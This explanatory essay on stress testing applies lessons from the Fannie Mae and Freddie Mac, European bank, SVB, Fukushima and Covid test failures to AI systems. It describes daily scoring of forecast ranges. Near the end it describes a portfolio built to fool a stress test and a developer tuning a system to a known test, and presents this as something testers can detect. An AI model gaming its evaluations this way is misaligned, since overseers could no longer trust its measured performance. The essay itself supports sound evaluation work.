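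The third step matters most for regulators, because it can show what share of the market can depend on one model before losses rise sharply. In the example above, increasing that share from 10% to 50% adds 3.6 percentage points to the fall, and a further increase to 80% adds another 12 points.

If one language model plays all the simulated traders outside the tested systems, they may panic together only because they share a model, and the test will exaggerate the danger. If the designer includes too many calm buyers, every crash will stop early. The tester should run the simulation with several sets of traders and report how much the result changes.

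## Comparing stress tests with what later happened

When a system fails after passing a stress test, the scenario may have been too mild or the test may have represented the system inaccurately. Sometimes the test showed warning signs, but nobody acted on them.

An investigator can check whether a bad scenario or a bad model caused a stress test to miss a failure by rerunning the test with the conditions that actually occurred. If the test now predicts the failure, the scenario was wrong, and if it still predicts survival, the model was wrong. Testers of AI systems usually run the real software, so "the model" here means whatever stands in for real use, such as simulated tools or generated payments. OpenAI ran this kind of check when it replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.4's release, and it traced its largest forecast errors mainly to the simulation.

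### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US mortgages. From 2002, their regulator, OFHEO, applied a stress test that required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions. Both reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. The government took them over in September 2008, and the rescue eventually cost $187.5 billion.

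Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. When they gave OFHEO's model the house prices and interest rates that actually followed, it predicted that only about 0.5% of the mortgages held in late 2007 would default within two years. About 2% did, so a harsher scenario alone would not have fixed the test.

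OFHEO had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, a loan with a deposit below 10% was about four times as likely to default as one with a deposit above 40%, but by the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely.

The scenario was too mild as well. House prices fell by 11% in the test and by almost 18% in reality. In the test, prices also rose for the first two and a half years, when the risk of default on new mortgages is increasing.

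Frame and colleagues then corrected the model and the scenario separately. The table shows when projected losses would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital of 0.45%.

| Model | OFHEO's house prices | Actual house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated each quarter, with extra variables | Late 2007 | Late 2006 |

Either correction alone brings the warning forward by roughly nine months to a year, and the two together by almost two years. The actual house prices, however, were known only in hindsight. Frame and colleagues don't think the mild scenario was necessarily a mistake, since protecting the companies against every possible crash might have cost more than it was worth, but the failure to update the model is harder to excuse.

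Even the corrected test had a serious gap, because it covered only the mortgages the companies held on the day of the test. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. An AI developer leaves the same gap by testing this month's system and then updating it every few weeks.

### European banks that passed

In July 2010, European supervisors published a stress test of 91 banks that projected €566 billion of losses over two years, according to CEBS (2010), the committee that coordinated it. Seven banks failed the test, none of them Irish. interest.co.nz listed the stressed capital ratios of Ireland's two largest banks as 6.5% for Allied Irish Banks and 7.1% for Bank of Ireland, against a pass mark of 6%. That December, Ireland agreed to a rescue programme of up to €67.5 billion for its banks and public finances.

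In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran its own test, using an outside firm's estimates of loan losses, and told four banks to raise €24 billion. The shortfall that the European test had missed was somewhat smaller, because the €24 billion included €5.3 billion of extra buffers and the Irish test used a stricter definition of capital.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *PCAR 2011 Review* (2012) compared the 2011 stress test with the following 18 months. The loan losses that banks had recognised were 12% above the projection for expected conditions and 37% below the projection for the stress scenario. Ireland's economy had grown faster in 2011 than the central bank expected. This suggests that the 2010 test's errors came mainly from misjudging loans that were already bad, and less from assuming too mild a recession.

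The next European test had a similar weakness. In July 2011 it ranked the Belgian-French bank Dexia 13th safest of 91. Three months later, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to restructure the bank and guarantee up to €90 billion of its financing. In a review of the episode, the European Court of Auditors noted that the test measured capital but not liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when lenders and depositors want it back. Simulating a more severe recession would therefore not have revealed a liquidity problem.

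The auditors also describe Bankia, a Spanish bank that passed with a stressed ratio of 5.4% against a pass mark of 5%. It later changed its 2011 result from a profit of €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion and asked for a €19 billion bailout. The banks calculated their own results, and the European Banking Authority had 15 people and four months to check the data from all 91 banks.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

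Silicon Valley Bank invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds while interest rates were near zero. Rates then rose by 4.5 percentage points in a year, and the bonds lost value. By the end of 2022, the bank had about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its equity. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March.

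The Federal Reserve's stress test could not have caught this because it would not have included the bank until 2024, and its 2022 scenario kept short-term rates near zero.

The bank's own tests did better. According to the Fed's review of the failure, which Barr led, the bank had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers assumed depositors would leave their money in the bank longer, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. The bank also repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests and responded partly by making the assumptions less cautious.

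At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, engineers originally planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the waves that reached a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. The tsunami of March 2011 was about 14 to 15 metres high and flooded buildings that stood 10 metres above the sea.

The original scenario was badly wrong, which shows how little protection the "worst on record" gives when the record is short. But in 2008 the company's engineers produced a much better one, using a government assessment of earthquake risks to calculate a possible wave of up to 15.7 metres. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, the company asked for further study and took no interim measures.

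The remedy for AI developers is mostly organisational. Before the test, they can specify who must act on a breach and by when. If anyone changes an assumption after a bad result, the report should show the result under both the old and new assumptions.

### Covid and the scenarios that preceded it

In February 2020, just before the pandemic reached the United States in force, the Fed published a stress-test scenario in which unemployment rose to 10% over about a year and a half. Actual unemployment rose from 3.5% to nearly 15% in two months. Share prices fell by 50% in the scenario, compared with about 34% in the real crash.

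Gil (2021), in *How to Stress Test for Extremely Unexpected Scenarios*, points out that unemployment rose fourfold in the pandemic, compared with about 2.5 times in earlier crises. Gil still thinks a reasonable scenario from before the pandemic would have prepared banks for the losses on loans and shares. Gil's company sells scenario tools, but the claim holds up fairly well, because government support kept many borrowers from defaulting. The pandemic was therefore a weak test of the banks, and Gil adds that losses could have been much worse without the support.

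European scenarios had been mild too. EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble* reports that EU auditors found that the shocks in the 2018 test, the last before the pandemic, were smaller than those of 2008. In that test's scenario, EU output fell by 2.7% over three years, whereas actual output fell by about 6% in 2020 alone.

A stress test can get a bank's total losses about right even when its scenario is wrong, because underestimating unemployment can offset failing to foresee government support. Such errors don't cancel out for machine-learning models, which respond to each input separately. For example, lenders let millions of customers postpone payments, so a clean payment record no longer meant that a borrower could afford the loan. The shift to online shopping caused a similar problem by raising FICO's fraud scores. The Fed's scenario had no variable for either change, so a bank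 could have held enough capital for the pandemic while its fraud model blocked customers' grocery purchases.

### Scoring yesterday's scenario

Famous failures can't show how often stress tests work. A bank that fails a test may raise more capital and survive, and nobody reports the collapse it avoided. Crises are also too rare to provide many comparisons. In *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, Cai, Haugh and Li propose checking a test every day instead, using the scenario the market has just produced.

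Banks often publish a table of predicted gains and losses for various shocks. The standard method changes the chosen variables and holds everything else fixed. Cai and colleagues show how this method can go wrong by simulating a market with known rules, where they can calculate the correct answer.

In one example, a trader has sold a one-month call option on a share index that stands at 5,000. The option lets the buyer purchase the index at 5,250, so the trader loses money when the index rises. The index depends on oil prices, interest rates and a credit factor based on the extra interest that risky companies pay. The tester shocks oil prices and interest rates but not the credit factor.

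The table shows the trader's loss when oil falls by 20%.

| Interest rates | Standard method | Credit moved to its expected value | Correct expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 0.3 points | $70.7 | $27.0 | $29.9 |
| Up 0.3 points | $68.5 | $85.0 | $88.2 |

The standard method gives almost the same loss in both cases, because interest rates have little direct effect on the index. They affect it mainly through credit. When rates fall, the credit factor tends to rise, which limits the index's rise to about 2% instead of the 4% the standard method implies, and the trader loses much less. When rates rise, credit pushes the index up a little further.

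Setting credit to its expected value removes most of the error. The remaining error, roughly $3, comes from uncertainty about the index's final level. Ending above the expected level costs the trader more than ending the same distance below it saves, so the average loss is bigger than the loss at the average index level.

A bank doesn't know the market's true rules, but comparing each day's prediction with the real gain or loss can reveal errors like these.

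#### Ranges instead of single figures

A single predicted loss will almost always be slightly wrong, so Cai and colleagues predict a range that should contain the result on, say, 90% of days. Their adaptive method starts with any model that produces such ranges and corrects it after each day:

new miss setting = old miss setting + *γ* × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the result fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the size of the correction. The miss setting is the miss rate the tester requests from the model, so a lower setting normally gives a wider range. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.01, a miss lowers the setting from 10% to 9.1%, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 10%.

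The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about how markets behave. After *T* days, the share of results inside the range differs from the target by at most:

(larger of the target hit and miss rates + *γ*) ÷ (*T* × *γ*)

In this example, the guaranteed bound is 4.6 percentage points after 2,000 days, or about eight years of trading. After one year it is 36 points, which is too loose to be useful. A larger *γ* tightens the guarantee but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

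Hitting the target doesn't prove that the ranges are good. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that always predicts the same number. Its ranges miss the outcome until the correction makes them infinitely wide, and alternating between misses and infinite ranges still gives the right share of hits.

Their other method gives more weight to past days that resemble the scenario. To predict what happens on a day when oil falls by 6%, it makes a central forecast and then measures how far such forecasts missed, mainly on days with similar falls. It can be accurate for each scenario separately, but only if there are enough similar days and the market keeps behaving the same way.

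#### Portfolios of S&P 500 options

Cai and colleagues tested both methods on options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They again simulated the market, this time with settings based on real data. One portfolio combined purchased options that pay out when shares fall with sold options that lose the seller money when shares rise. They evaluated it on 4,000 simulated days.

The other portfolio was built to fool the stress test. Its manager knew that four factors drove the market, but the risk team tested only two. An optimisation program chose positions that would profit if the third factor rose, while keeping the standard method's result between −$3 and +$3 in every tested scenario. The table shows how well each method's 90% ranges worked.

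| Method | Ordinary portfolio: results inside | Average width | Deceptive portfolio: results inside | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the market's true rules | 90.0% | $27 | 90.0% | $16 |
| Past gains and losses | 99.8% | $163 | 99.6% | $2,645 |
| Standard method plus its past errors | 92.1% | $53 | 91.7% | $1,113 |
| Adaptive, with a neural network | 89.9% | $29 | 89.9% | $19 |
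| Similar past days, with a neural network | 90.0% | $28 | 92.6% | $21 |

The ranges from the two simple methods also contained at least 90% of the results, but they were too wide to be useful. For the deceptive portfolio, a risk manager would learn only that the result should fall within a range more than $1,000 wide.

In one scenario, the index rises by 1.5% and a volatility factor falls sharply. The standard method estimates a loss of $3 on the deceptive portfolio, but the correct expected loss is $20.5. The adaptive method gives a range of losses from $8.6 to $32.1. For a comparison portfolio designed to be neutral to all four factors, the range is only $5 wide. The wider range for the deceptive portfolio gives the risk team good reason to investigate it, even though the team does not know about the third factor.

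The same sign is useful for AI systems. If a system's results vary a lot between days that look alike on every tested variable, something untested is probably affecting them. If a developer has tuned the system to a known test, a weakness may show up in the spread of results but not in the average.

### Daily checks on an AI system

The hypothetical payment system could have a check like this:

1. At the end of each day, the tester measures the conditions, such as the share of purchases made online and how late the records arrived.
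2. The tester builds a scenario with those conditions from payments recorded on earlier days, so that it doesn't contain the answer.
3. A copy of that morning's system runs on the scenario several times, which gives a range for the share of genuine payments blocked.
4. Once customers have had time to report fraud, the tester compares the range with what really happened.

Comparing a stress test with what later happened checks whether the test's scenarios and simulated surroundings produce the right results, not how often a scenario will occur. It is also of limited use for judging attacks, because past fraudsters may not have tried the methods that future ones will use.

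A day may be too short a period for checking forecasts about a language model. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies and the developer grades 10,000 replies a day, a typical day contains two cases. A month contains about 60, which is enough to measure the rate to within about 13%. The developer can also score forecasts for particular conditions, such as a week when a search tool kept failing. OpenAI does a slower version of the same check when it compares its forecasts with real conversations after each release.

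### Why success on mild days isn't enough

Suppose a tester scores ranges that are meant to contain the result on 90% of days, using 1,000 days of which ten are severe. If the ranges miss on all ten severe days and on 90 of the others, they still contain the result on exactly 90% of days. The overall score is therefore perfect, even though the ranges failed on all the days that matter most.

Cai and colleagues found a milder version of this in the option example. They aimed for ranges that would contain half the results, and gave the adaptive method a model that underestimated random movements in the index. With a typical setting, its ranges contained between 25% and 69% of results, depending on the scenario. The method based on similar days came closer to half, at 40% to 53%, but the researchers had given it the correct average for each scenario, which a real bank wouldn't have. In the deceptive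 portfolio's worst scenario, its range was from a loss of $13 to a gain of $4.8, which excluded the correct expected loss of $20.5.

Severe days are worth scoring separately, but ten days don't provide much evidence. If the ranges contain eight of the ten results, their true success rate could easily be 90% or 60%. Extreme value forecasts of language-model failures have a similar problem, since most were useful but some missed by a factor of a thousand or more.

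The mortgage model's errors were fairly small from 2002 to 2006, so the model might have passed routine checks throughout that period. When house prices fell, the errors became enormous. The one clue beforehand was that the model consistently predicted too few defaults, whereas random errors would have included overestimates too.

Testers should therefore look at the direction of the errors and at whether they grow as conditions get worse. Suppose the payment test has these results:

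| Odds of buying online | Predicted share blocked | Actual share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| × 1.25 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| × 1.5 | 1.6% | 2.4% |

For a doubling of the odds, the test predicts 2.4%, well within the 5% limit. But the error has grown from zero to 0.2 points and then to 0.8. If it quadrupled again, the real figure would be 5.6%, above the limit. The tester can't be sure that the pattern will continue, but shouldn't treat the 2.4% as a pass.

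People testing an AI system can also create some moderately severe days on purpose, which a bank can't do with a market crash. For example, they can send live payments to a copy of the payment system and delay its records by 30 minutes, while the real system keeps making the decisions. They can then compare the copy's mistakes with those the stress test predicted for late records. This works for faults that testers can cause, but not for changes in how people shop.
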